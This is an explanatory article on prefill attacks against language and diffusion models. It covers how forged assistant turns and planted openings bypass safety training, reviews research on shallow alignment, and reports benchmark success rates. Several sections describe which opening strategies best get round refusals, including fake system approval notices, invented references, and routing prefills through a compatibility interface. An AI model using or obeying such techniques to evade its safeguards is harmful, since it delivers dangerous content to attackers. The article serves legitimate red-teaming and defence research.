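# When generative models continue planted partial outputs and when they override them

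## How someone else's words or pixels become part of a model's output

A generative model is a computer program that produces text, images or other material after training on many examples. It builds an essay or a picture in steps, and each step takes the output of the earlier steps as input. Anyone who can change that partial output can therefore influence everything that comes after it. *Planted content* is material that someone else made and that the model receives as part of its own output so far. It may be the first sentence of a reply, a stretch of reasoning, an earlier turn in a conversation, a few words in the middle of a paragraph or the left half of a picture. The model may continue in the direction the planted content sets or return to what it would have produced without it. Either can be right, depending on who planted the content and why.

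### Text written from left to right

Most chatbots run on *autoregressive models*, which write one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of a word. Given a request $x$ and the tokens written so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

$$p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the network again on the longer sequence. Suppose a user asks the model to choose between indie games and blockbuster games. "Indie" may be the likeliest first token. Once it stands in the sequence, "games" becomes very likely as the second, and so on until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is the product of the steps:

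$$p(y_1, \ldots, y_n \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Planting an opening means fixing the first $k$ tokens by hand. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the planted tokens with a hat, and the model's own work then begins at position $k+1$:

$$y_{k+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{y}_1, \ldots, \hat{y}_k)$$

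This is the same conditional distribution as before. The hats are notation for the reader. The network receives only the tokens and their order, with no record of who chose them, so only the words themselves could reveal that they were planted. Planting also removes the first $k$ factors from the product, so an opening that the model would write once in a million replies is now certain, and the model generates only what follows.

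The network also processes a conversation as one sequence. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for a widely used software library, explains how the software combines the messages. Each message has a role, such as user or assistant. The chat template, a formatting rule that comes with the model, joins the messages and inserts control tokens to mark who is speaking. These tokens vary a good deal between models, and even Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models built on the same base model, use different ones. To get a reply, the software normally ends the sequence with a marker that opens an assistant turn. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

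To plant an opening, the software takes an assistant message that somebody has already begun and removes the tokens that would close it. The model then continues the message from where it stops. Planted content at the start of a reply is called a *prefill*. In the documentation's harmless example, the user wants an answer in JSON, a format for structured data, and the assistant's message already contains the opening brace and the first field name. The same function can leave open the *reasoning channel*, the part of the output where a model works through a problem before its final answer.

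A developer can write the model's earlier turns just as easily. Developers usually send requests to a model from their own program, through an application programming interface (API). Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes its interface as stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation with every request. The guide adds that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, Anthropic's model. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each text request as independent, although OpenAI can also store the conversation on its own servers. Anthropic began testing a similar option on 2 November 2026, according to its *Release notes*.

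A service that keeps no copy of the conversation has nothing to compare the incoming history with. The template puts the same markers around a forged assistant turn as around a real one. In *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel*, Brůna, Bridges and Ek (2026) trace the weakness to the combination of statelessness, which lets an outsider supply "previous output" that the model never generated, and autoregression, which makes every later token depend on it.

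### Text and pictures that take shape all at once

A *masked diffusion language model* starts from a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps. At each step the network computes a distribution $p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$ for every blank position $i$, given all the words already in place, and the software fills some of the blanks. *Reasoning with Latent Tokens in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that in the standard procedure, a token stays fixed once it is filled in. *Edit-Based Refinement for Parallel Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) stresses that, unlike left-to-right generation, this process has no set order and the model can predict many positions in parallel. The words on both sides of a gap shape what goes into it. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) gives the example of two blanks followed by "is the 46th president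 of the United States", which the model fills with "Joe Biden". Planted content can therefore sit anywhere, including at the end, and *The Devil behind the mask* (2025) points out that the model cannot alter tokens outside the blanks. An autoregressive model can always follow a planted opening with "that said", but a masked diffusion model whose last sentence is already in place has to fit any correction in before it.

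An *image diffusion model* starts from random noise, and at each step a network removes a little of it until a picture remains, usually with a written description as a guide. There are two common ways to plant content. In inpainting, a person supplies a picture with a hole in it, and the model generates what goes in the hole while the software preserves the surroundings. Alternatively, a person supplies an unfinished picture, either an existing image with noise added or the half-finished result of another run, and the model completes it. Each step recomputes the whole canvas. A planted shape can therefore fade or turn into something else unless the software keeps putting it back, and it is more likely to survive if it goes in late, when little noise is left. (The mathematics comes with the discussion of inpainting.)

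### Who can plant content, and by what route

Someone running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters the developer has published for download, has the most control. On their own machine, they decide every token the network receives. They can also switch off any filter around the model, as Struppek and colleagues note, which leaves only the model's training to stop a harmful reply.

Research on planted openings as an attack goes back to *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, by Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023). Their "priming attacks" required only that the attacker could get a next-token prediction for any input. They put 485 harmful requests to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, and had a second model write the openings. The attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests for which an attack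 obtains a harmful reply, rose from under 1% to 66% as judged by an automatic classifier, and to 91% as judged by one of the researchers, who read the replies. Llama 2 is long out of date, so these figures don't describe current models, but the method has hardly changed.

An API customer has less freedom, because the service decides which fields they can fill in. Brůna and colleagues assume an attacker who has only an ordinary account and knowledge of the message format, with no access to the model's parameters. Whether that is enough depends on the service, since some accept prefills and others reject or ignore them. Vega and colleagues had already identified the remedy in 2023, which is to confine the customer's text to the user's part of the sequence and assemble the rest on a server the customer cannot reach.

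The third possibility is that someone alters a stored conversation. Microsoft's *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025) reports the closest documented case. It found that a user could insert an invented assistant turn into services that relied on a history sent by the customer's software, but not into products that kept the history on their own servers, such as Copilot and ChatGPT. In Microsoft's tests the user forged their own conversation, but someone who could edit the file or database where an application keeps other people's conversations between requests could exploit the same weakness, and the victim might never see the change. Moving the history to a server helps only as far as that server is secure.

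Microsoft also suggested that providers sign each history with a secret key, so that an altered one would fail a check. Anthropic has since built a narrower check, meant to stop competitors from extracting Claude's reasoning to train their own models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on its newer models the API checks whether an encrypted block of reasoning comes back with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails, unless the developer has chosen to have the reasoning blocks dropped, in which case the edited history goes through. The check therefore does little against a forged conversation that contains no reasoning blocks.

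It helps to separate the planted text from the way it gets in, a distinction Brůna and colleagues borrow from the study of malware, where a payload can arrive by many delivery mechanisms. An opening can arrive through a prefill field, a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that dictates how the reply must begin, a run of examples that establish a pattern, or a setting that raises the probability of chosen tokens. Closing one route may leave another open. When Brůna and colleagues tested Gemini 3, Google's own interface had stopped accepting prefills, but a second interface, provided for compatibility with OpenAI's format, still took them. When a system prompt dictates the opening, the model itself writes the words, so strictly speaking nobody has planted them, but the next token still depends on the same text. A service that rejects prefills blocks one route, but this is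 no evidence about how the underlying model would behave if the text reached it.

### Why a model should often carry on

Planting content is also an ordinary programming technique. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended starting the reply with a single brace, so that Claude would skip the preamble and write JSON, or with a character's name in brackets, to keep Claude in role through a long game. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* adds more uses, including resuming a reply that broke off, refreshing the context of a long conversation, and steering around unnecessary refusals. That last use works the same way as an attack and differs in whether the refusal was warranted. Image editing has an equivalent, since someone who wants a passer-by removed from a holiday photograph expects the beach to stay as it was.

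Safety researchers also plant content. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations in which researchers write the start of some misconduct as if the model had produced it, then check whether the model continues it.

Many of these uses depend on the model continuing an opening it did not write. Anthropic gives the example of a multiple-choice question on the Latin for "ant". The prefill stops just after an opening bracket, the model supplies the letter C, and the API returns only that letter, which the developer's program joins to the prefill. If the model had started afresh with a polite sentence, the program would have joined that sentence to an unclosed bracket. Anthropic's recent models no longer accept prefills. In its guide, Anthropic suggests substitutes such as an instruction in the system prompt, but acknowledges that an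 instruction does not guarantee how a reply starts.

### Defer, override and detect

The terms for how a model responds to a planted partial output are easiest to learn from a harmless example in Wang and colleagues' work on forged turns. A model that regularly picks indie games over blockbusters is asked again which it prefers. This time, someone has already written the start of its reply, a few lines praising blockbusters for their budgets and polish that break off mid-sentence.

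A model *defers* when it continues in the direction the planted content sets. For example, if the planted text is an unfinished sentence praising blockbusters, the model finishes the sentence, adds more praise and concludes that blockbusters are the better choice.

To *override* is to leave that direction and return to what the model would have done unaided. Here, the model breaks off and writes that it would pick indie games because they take more creative risks. Some papers call this resistance, and definitions vary slightly. Wang and colleagues also count replies that only hedge away from the planted position. Under any definition, one has to know the model's usual answer beforehand, because if the planted lines had praised indie games, deferring and overriding would have been indistinguishable.

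A *late override* comes only after the model has added substantial unwanted content. Here the model writes three more paragraphs arguing that blockbusters are superior, then reverses itself in the last line. This is merely odd when the subject is games, but if the request is dangerous, the attacker already has the harmful content by then. Vega and colleagues therefore labelled a reply harmful even if the model backed out afterwards. Brůna and colleagues use a finer scale. They count a reply as a "partial hit" if it gives more than one sentence of harmful material before the model cuts itself off, and as a full hit if it has already given enough harmful material, whatever follows.

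A *false override* is the opposite mistake, in which the model abandons a legitimate partial output that it should have continued. Suppose the user has been assigned the blockbuster side in a school debate, has written the first lines of the speech and wants the model to continue it. The planted words and the model's usual preference can be the same as in the first case, but switching to indie games would now spoil the speech. The correct response therefore depends on more than the opening, including what the user asked for and whether continuing would do any harm.

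*Detection* means that the model correctly says, whether or not it is asked, that planted content was not its own. Being right about planted sentences is not enough to show detection, since a model that disowned every sentence would also be right about those. Detection and overriding can each occur without the other. A model can identify the lines about blockbusters as planted and still go on praising blockbusters, or it can return to indie games while maintaining that it wrote every word. Wang and colleagues observed both.

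## Why a model tends to continue what it is given

Developers usually make a chatbot in two stages. First they train a network to predict the next token in a very large amount of text, which gives a *base model*. Most text keeps to its subject and point of view, so a network that predicts text well learns to do the same, and a base model given half a recipe writes the other half. Developers then train the base model further to answer questions and refuse dangerous ones, which gives an *aligned model*. In its ordinary form, this later training changes how replies begin far more than how they continue, so it mostly doesn't teach the model to stop partway through a dangerous reply, though in principle it could.

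### Safety training changes the opening most

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared aligned models with the base models they came from, one token at a time. The comparison needed dangerous replies already under way, which an aligned model would rarely write. They therefore took the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and had a version of GPT-3.5 whose safeguards no longer worked write an answer to each. At every position $k$ in an answer $y$, they gave both models the request $x$ and the answer so far, and measured how far apart the two predictions for the next token were. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

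$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(k) = \sum_{v} \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose a film club's chatbot has learned to answer requests for spoilers with "Sorry, I can't give away the ending." The aligned model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.98 as the first word, the base model gives it 0.02, and in both models the same single other word takes up the rest. The divergence is then about 3.7. A few words later, the aligned model might give the next word 0.99 and the base model 0.98, and the divergence would be about 0.003.

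For both families they tested, Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than afterwards. This pattern is called *shallow alignment*, meaning that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly in the first few tokens of its reply. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found a similar drop in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, from about 1.8 at the start of a reply to about 0.5 later. They also showed that the remaining similarity to the base model helps planted openings succeed. When they penalised, at every step, the tokens that the base model rated more highly than the aligned model did, the success rate of a four-token planted opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%.

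Refusals need so little training because a base model can already continue a refusal once it has started. When Qi and colleagues began the base models' replies with a few words of refusal, the rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama 2, depending on the wording, and from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making the first words of a refusal likely, because the model learned to continue from them in pretraining. An attacker can exploit the same tendency to continue. As Qi and colleagues planted more tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate against the aligned models climbed quickly from near zero to over 50%.

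Ordinary training also gives a model little practice at recovering from a bad opening. People who write example replies have no natural reason to begin a dangerous answer and then refuse to finish it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own replies and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, but a model that almost always opens with a refusal almost never produces a bad opening to recover from.

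### A confident prediction leaves little to correct

That explains why models rarely train on bad openings, but not why training on complete refusals, which may be hundreds of tokens long, should mainly affect the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that starts from the arithmetic of training.

A network gives each token in its vocabulary a score, the *logit* $z$, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. For the correct token $c$:

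$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

In supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example replies, the loss on that token is $-\log p_c$. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the score, and training adjusts the network in proportion to it:

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_c)}{\partial z_c} = p_c - 1$$

Its size is therefore $1 - p_c$, the probability that the model had given to everything else.

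| Probability of the correct token | Loss | Size of the gradient on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

For the film club's chatbot, the word "Sorry" might start with a probability of 0.02 and receive a push of 0.98. If the base model already gives a later word a probability of 0.99, that word receives a push of 0.01, about a hundredth as much.

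Qi and colleagues had observed something similar when they undid safety training by fine-tuning the chat version of Llama 2 on 100 harmful answers. The aligned model assigned very low probability to the openings of these answers, and both the loss and the gradient were largest on the first few tokens. Six training steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 87.9%.

Lyu and colleagues call the underlying tendency *autoregressive consistency*. In their definition, a base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text $\mathbf{x}$ in the set and every $\epsilon > 0$, there is a position $t_c$ such that

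$$p_{\text{base}}(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t) > 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t > t_c$$

Once enough of the text is in place, the model becomes nearly certain of each next token. Any finite text meets this condition trivially if $t_c$ is its last position, so the definition is informative only when $t_c$ comes early.

Their theorem assumes a base model that is nearly certain in this way about the later tokens of the replies in its safety training. It covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. For DPO, the model must be nearly certain about the later tokens of the harmful replies as well as the refusals. In the proof, the gradients at these later tokens are small, so one training step barely changes the model's predictions there. The predictions stay nearly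 certain, which keeps the gradients small at the next step, and the same argument applies until training ends. The trained model's predictions for later tokens are therefore close to the base model's, so if someone plants a long enough harmful opening, the model continues it much as the base model would.

The theorem also assumes that the network responds smoothly to changes in its parameters, and that the learning rate is small enough, given the number of steps, to cap how far training can move the model in total. Lyu and colleagues assume that training succeeds on the early tokens and prove that it leaves the later ones largely unchanged.

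### The predictions are less certain than the theorem needs

The weak point is the near-certainty. Lyu and colleagues measured it in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at around 0.5. They offer this as a softer analogue of their assumption, and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, where many wordings would do equally well. That is fair as a description of language, but it doesn't rescue the theorem. The proof limits what a late token can contribute to the gradient to

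$$\frac{C\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}$$

where $C$ caps how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ the limit is about $0.14\,C$, which is a real restriction. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ it is $2C$, and no token could contribute more than about $1.41\,C$ anyway.

The toy calculation has the same problem. A token with a probability of 0.5 gets a push of 0.50, roughly half of what the surprising first token received, and a refusal has many more late tokens than early ones. Even at 0.01 each, the pushes on 300 late tokens could add up to 3 if they all pointed the same way.

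The pushes may well cancel, though. Suppose half the training refusals continue with "give away" and half with "reveal", and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. Each refusal raises the score of its own wording by as much as a refusal with the other wording lowers it, so the scores don't change over the whole set. On this version of the argument, the model learns little from late tokens because the base model already predicts the different refusals in the right proportions, even if it is unsure about any one word. This condition is weaker than near-certainty and more believable. The measured probabilities don't test it, since a model can average 0.5 and still have the wrong proportions.

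Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning without assuming confident predictions. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm of the finished reply, given its first $t$ tokens. Young proves that the gradient from position $t$ equals the covariance between $h_t$ and the direction in parameter space that makes the chosen token more likely. A position therefore contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

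In the spoiler example, suppose the chatbot is equally likely to begin with "Well" or "Sorry", and the chance of a spoiler is 0.90 after "Well" and 0.02 after "Sorry". The gradient on the difference between their logits is $0.5 \times 0.5 \times (0.90 - 0.02) = 0.22$. After "Sorry, I can't", the chance of a spoiler may be 0.01 whether the next word is "give" or "reveal". The gradient is then zero, even though either word was quite likely. Young's term for the point after which nothing changes the expected harm is the *harm horizon*.

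This fits the measured probabilities better than near-certainty does, but it too is idealised, since it assumes a fixed and known measure of harm, and Young supports it with proofs rather than experiments. It also applies only to replies the model produces in training. If a model never goes from a refusal to a dangerous answer by itself, training has no harm to correct there, and it remains an open question what the model does when someone else forces the change.

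Two other proposals could also be true. Bach and colleagues argue that early tokens receive stronger training signals because every later prediction depends on them, while a late token affects few predictions besides its own. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues find that what distinguishes preferred replies from rejected ones in preference data is often in the early tokens. If so, even a model that learned perfectly from that data would learn more about how to begin a reply than how to end one.

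If shallowness comes from the training, different training should spread its effect differently over the reply, and sometimes it does. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports a KL divergence that stays high throughout replies to safety-related requests. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the request before it commits to an answer. It finds that training has the largest effect around the point where the model decides, after which the trained and untrained versions converge.

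However, a high divergence late in a reply does not prove that the model can recover. All positions share the same parameters, so training on the opening also changes later predictions, and Young shows that beyond the harm horizon these side effects have no correlation with harm. A late divergence could consist of changes in punctuation and style. This is a practical concern because the tokens on which Bach and colleagues' base and aligned models differed most were largely formatting and common words. Testing whether a model can recover requires planting a partial output and observing how the model responds.

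### Planting harmful text inside a refusal

In one such test, Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal off at a random point, added the first few tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. In the spoiler example, the partial reply might read: "Sorry, I can't give away the ending, because half the fun is finding out. In the last scene, the detective". A model that continues the planted text would go on to describe what the detective does.

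On the chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, this *random insertion attack* had an ASR above 75% on HEx-PHI. Longer harmful spans generally worked better, but even ten tokens were often enough. The refusal before the span gave almost no protection. Lyu and colleagues also trained Llama 2 further on ordinary refusals, then compared planting harmful tokens inside a refusal with planting them at the start of a reply. The ASR was 76.6% inside a refusal and 75.3% at the start of a reply with 25 planted tokens, and 85.8% and 84.3% with 100.

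The scoring was crude because it counted an attack as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so a harmless reply that wandered off topic would count too. Such errors seem to be rare for planted openings. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, checked 48 replies from a small chat model that contained no refusal phrase and found that 45 were harmful. That check didn't cover insertions, so the exact figures for them are less certain, but misjudged replies would have to be very common to overturn the result.

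These replies begin with a refusal, sometimes a long one, but harmful text comes after it, and the model usually follows the more recent text. This agrees with the KL measurements, since a model whose late predictions resemble a base model's will continue late text as a base model does. The opening words alone therefore don't keep a reply safe, although they were enough for the base models when Qi and colleagues planted a refusal and nothing else. Even if a developer guaranteed that every reply opened with the right words, anyone able to write later in the reply could still redirect the model, which is why Lyu and colleagues also train models to recover from the middle of a reply.

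### What happens inside the network

Recent text could affect the output more than earlier text because the network gives it more weight. A language model draws on earlier tokens through *attention*, in which many small components, called heads, each assign weights to the tokens so far. *Sugar-Coated Poison* (2025) measured these weights over 512 generated tokens. The weight on the user's request fell as the reply grew, and the weight on the reply itself became concentrated in its most recent tokens. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 to 0.8. *Attention Slipping* (2025) describes a related loss of attention to the unsafe part of a request across different models and types of attack.

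Measurements like these show what accompanies a successful attack but not what causes it, so Kwon tested the effect of blocking the model's attention to the planted words. With a short planted opening that agreed to help, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small chat model from Alibaba, refused only 3% of 100 harmful requests. When Kwon stopped the early part of the reply from attending to the opening, refusals rose to 24%, and the share of replies with harmful instructions fell from 51% to 18%. Taking the same amount of attention away from other words resulted in 1% refusals and 50% replies with harmful instructions. Stopping later parts of the reply from attending to the opening made hardly any difference.

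Kwon repeated the experiment on the base version of the model, which has no safety training for an attack to defeat. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, while the comparison condition stayed at 64%. This is strong evidence for the general idea behind autoregressive consistency. The planted opening seems to influence the model mainly through the ordinary dependence of text on what precedes it, and much less by switching off a safety mechanism. Safety training mostly determines what the model produces when that influence weakens, which is a refusal in the chat model and poorer text in the base model. Attention to the opening explains only part of the effect, since three quarters of the chat model's replies still contained no refusal.

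Failure to recognise the danger doesn't explain the compliance either. Kwon trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones at the last token of the request. A planted opening comes after that token, so it can't alter the reading. Harmful requests that the model answered after a planted opening scored about as high as those it refused without one, averaging 0.975 and 0.966, while harmless requests averaged 0.055. The model therefore wasn't answering only the requests that it registered weakly. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that information about harmfulness is also available deep into a reply. It is hard to read from the latest generated token, but becomes clear if one inserts the markers that normally open an assistant's turn.

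Other researchers have looked for refusal in the network's activity. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) traces this work to Arditi and colleagues (2024), who described refusal as a single direction, a pattern of activity that one can add to make a model refuse or remove to make it comply. Later studies distinguished recognizing harm from refusing, which helps to explain how a model can recognize a request as dangerous and answer it anyway. But a single direction seems too simple to account for planted openings. When Kwon added the direction for harm back into the reply, refusals returned in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for an unrelated direction of the same strength. A fuller correction, the average difference between the network's state while refusing and its state while complying, restored refusals in 74% of cases on new requests, while a random change of equal size restored none.

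Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, describe more of a contest between continuing and refusing. They moved a phrase that invites the model to continue from inside the user's message to just after it, which made harmful answers much more common. They then switched off individual attention heads and found that some hold harmful answers back ("safety heads") and others promote them ("continuation heads"). In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the attack succeeded on 16% of the requests in one benchmark. Amplifying three safety heads fivefold cut this to 4.4%, and amplifying three continuation heads raised it to 64.2%.

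Kwon's results seem to contradict this, because switching off any single head in Qwen2.5-1.5B left its refusals completely intact. But Kwon tested the model without an attack, when it refused every request by a wide margin. Deng and colleagues tested a model that an attack had already brought close to the boundary between refusing and complying, where a small change could alter the outcome. A head labelled as promoting harmful answers may also be helping to produce fluent text in general, so the labels describe a head's effect in this test and perhaps not its purpose. Even the safety heads differed between models, mainly recognising harm in Llama 2 and mainly carrying out the refusal in Qwen2.5 7B.

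All of these experiments need access to a model's internals, and researchers have run them mostly on open models far smaller than today's leading systems. Scale may matter even among these smaller models. Kwon found that in the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 24% of refusals persisted despite the same planted opening. Blocking attention to the opening no longer clearly restored the rest, although it still cut harmful content from 68% to 30% in the base version. The wording of the opening also mattered. In the smallest model, adding the direction for harm reversed a one-word agreement in 86% of cases, but it reversed a longer opening that promised a detailed answer in at most 12%.

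## Planted openings in chat models

Planted openings take seconds to write, so their importance depends on how often they work and who can use them. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest test so far. They tried planted openings on 50 open-weight models from six developers and obtained harmful answers from every model.

### Planted openings against repeated asking

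Struppek and colleagues used ClearHarm as their main set of requests. It contains 179 questions with unmistakably harmful aims, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They devised 23 kinds of opening, which they call strategies, and prepared five versions of each for every request. Most of the openings came from a copy of Google's Gemma 3 27B that no longer refused harmful requests. In the main experiment, every model received the same openings, none tailored to a particular model.

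Two other AI models judged the replies. GPT-OSS-Safeguard rated from 0 to 5 how much a reply would help someone do harm, and Qwen3Guard classed it as harmful or not. The main results count a reply as a success only if the first judge gave it at least 4 and the second classed it as harmful. Neither judge was given the planted words, so the attacker's own text couldn't raise the score.

Requiring both judges to agree makes a large difference to the results. Qwen3-Next Instruct, a chat model from Alibaba, received each request many times without a planted opening. Qwen3Guard flagged at least one reply as harmful for 70% of the requests and GPT-OSS-Safeguard for 11%, but both flagged the same reply for only 7%. With Qwen3Guard as the only judge, the model would have looked unsafe even without an attack.

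Those repeated plain requests were the study's baseline. A chatbot normally picks its words partly at random, so someone who asks the same thing a hundred times may get a harmful answer just by repeating the request. An attacker with 23 strategies in five versions each has 115 attempts, so Struppek and colleagues also put each request to each model 115 times without an opening. To match a single strategy, which has five attempts, they split the plain replies into 23 groups of five and reported the group that did best.

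Among the larger recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7, 87% for Qwen3-Next Instruct (the paper's summary puts it above 90%, but the detailed results don't), and between 90% and 96% for GPT-OSS-120B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1. Counting a request as a success if any of the 115 openings worked, the rate was at least 96% for all five. Qwen3-Next Thinking was lower, at 32% for the best strategy and 75% for any opening. Several of these models reason before they answer, which makes it harder to decide where to plant the text and what to count as harmful output (see the section on planted reasoning).

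The effect is easier to see in chat models that answer directly. The table gives the share of ClearHarm requests for which Struppek and colleagues obtained a harmful reply.

| Model | 5 plain requests | 5 versions of the best opening | 115 plain requests | 115 openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 93% | 93% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 93% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23% | 91% | 67% | 97% |
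| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 88% | 81% | 97% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | 6% | 87% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-2507 235B Instruct | 1% | 88% | 1% | 97% |

For Llama 3.1 8B, a planted opening mostly saves time, since repeating plain requests gets harmful answers to nearly as many of them. The largest Qwen model almost never answered plain harmful requests, even when they were repeated, but it answered 97% of them when given planted openings. How reliably a model refuses direct questions is therefore a very poor guide to how it will respond when someone else has written its first words. Shallow alignment would produce this pattern, since it mainly protects the opening words of a response.

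Larger models were also not consistently better at resisting planted openings. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the larger models resisted 115 plain requests better, but the planted openings worked about equally well on all three models. Success rates near 100% leave little room for differences to show, but the larger models didn't have much of an advantage against the best single strategy either. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family of reasoning models, the larger versions were easier to attack. Struppek and colleagues conclude that training data and alignment matter more than the number of parameters.

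The results extend beyond weapons questions. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 requests covering disinformation, hate, crime and other harms, the same six models complied with between 90% and 96% of requests, counting a request if at least one planted opening worked.

The percentages have several limitations. No human judged the replies systematically, although a manual check found only a few errors in each direction. Nobody tested whether the answers were correct, since that would have taken sensitive expertise, and a detailed answer about a nerve agent can still be wrong. Struppek and colleagues expect most answers to be right because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. The requests were also fairly general, so a success doesn't show that the model could solve a hard technical problem for an attacker. The newest models in the study date from late 2025, so later releases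 could do better.

### Starting the answer works better than agreeing to give one

A cheerful agreement to help is the best-known planted opening and one of the weakest. Averaged over the six large recent models, generic agreement succeeded on 19.6% of requests, compared with 47.1% for agreement that named the topic. For the film club's chatbot that keeps endings secret, a generic opening would be "Sure, I can help with that", and one that names the topic would be "Sure, I can tell you how the film ends". Brůna and colleagues found the same ordering in newer commercial models, most clearly in DeepSeek V4 Flash.

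A likely reason is that the model can refuse after the generic opening without contradicting it. For example, "Sure, I can help with that. I won't spoil the ending, but the first half is about a lighthouse keeper" is a coherent reply. A refusal would contradict an opening that had already promised the ending.

Three strategies did even better than naming the topic. Openings that imitated a system notice approving the request averaged 73.7%, openings with invented scholarly references 67.5%, and openings that announced a set of instructions 67.3%. The last kind contains no agreement and only puts the model at the point where the instructions would begin. This fits the account of autoregressive consistency better than the idea that the model was persuaded, since an announcement contains no argument.

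Openings that disrupted the text, for example by reversing words or breaking them up with punctuation, mostly worked poorly. This also makes sense if the attack relies on ordinary continuation, because models have learned to continue very little text like this. But these results are averages, and they varied a lot between models. Switching to another language worked well on GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2-Thinking and less well on others, so an attacker who can try several kinds of opening has an advantage over one who uses only one.

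A planted opening doesn't necessarily make a model less capable. Struppek and colleagues had the two Qwen3-Next models solve mathematics problems from planted openings, and the models scored about as well as usual with most strategies. Scores fell mainly with openings that disrupted the text, which were also poor attacks.

### Why other studies report different numbers

Much smaller experiments can produce equally high success rates. In *Sockpuppetting*, Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 100 requests from AdvBench, an older benchmark. They used three openings, all simple variations on the same sentence. At least one opening worked on 22% of requests for Gemma 7B, 90% for Llama 3.1 8B and 99% for Qwen3 8B.

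The standard opening succeeded on 61% of requests for Qwen3 8B, and a small change to its punctuation and layout raised this to 98%. The same change had no such effect on the other two models. Qwen3 8B was also the least likely of the three to answer the requests without an attack. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise anyone testing a defence to try a range of openings, since a model that resists only the standard one may look much safer than it is.

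The researchers also tried a method in which a program searches for a string of tokens that, placed at the start of the reply, makes the model likely to continue with an answer. The same string is used for every request. The strongest version took about 119 hours on a high-end graphics processor across the three models, compared with about 7 hours for the whole experiment with simple openings. It did better than the simple openings on Gemma, at 31%, but worse on the other two models.

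Gemma resisted partly because it often began to follow the planted opening, announced a list of steps and then refused, sometimes without a coherent transition. All three models did this occasionally, Gemma apparently the most and Qwen the least. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis could not establish why, but the behaviour shows that even a small model can break off a reply that has started badly.

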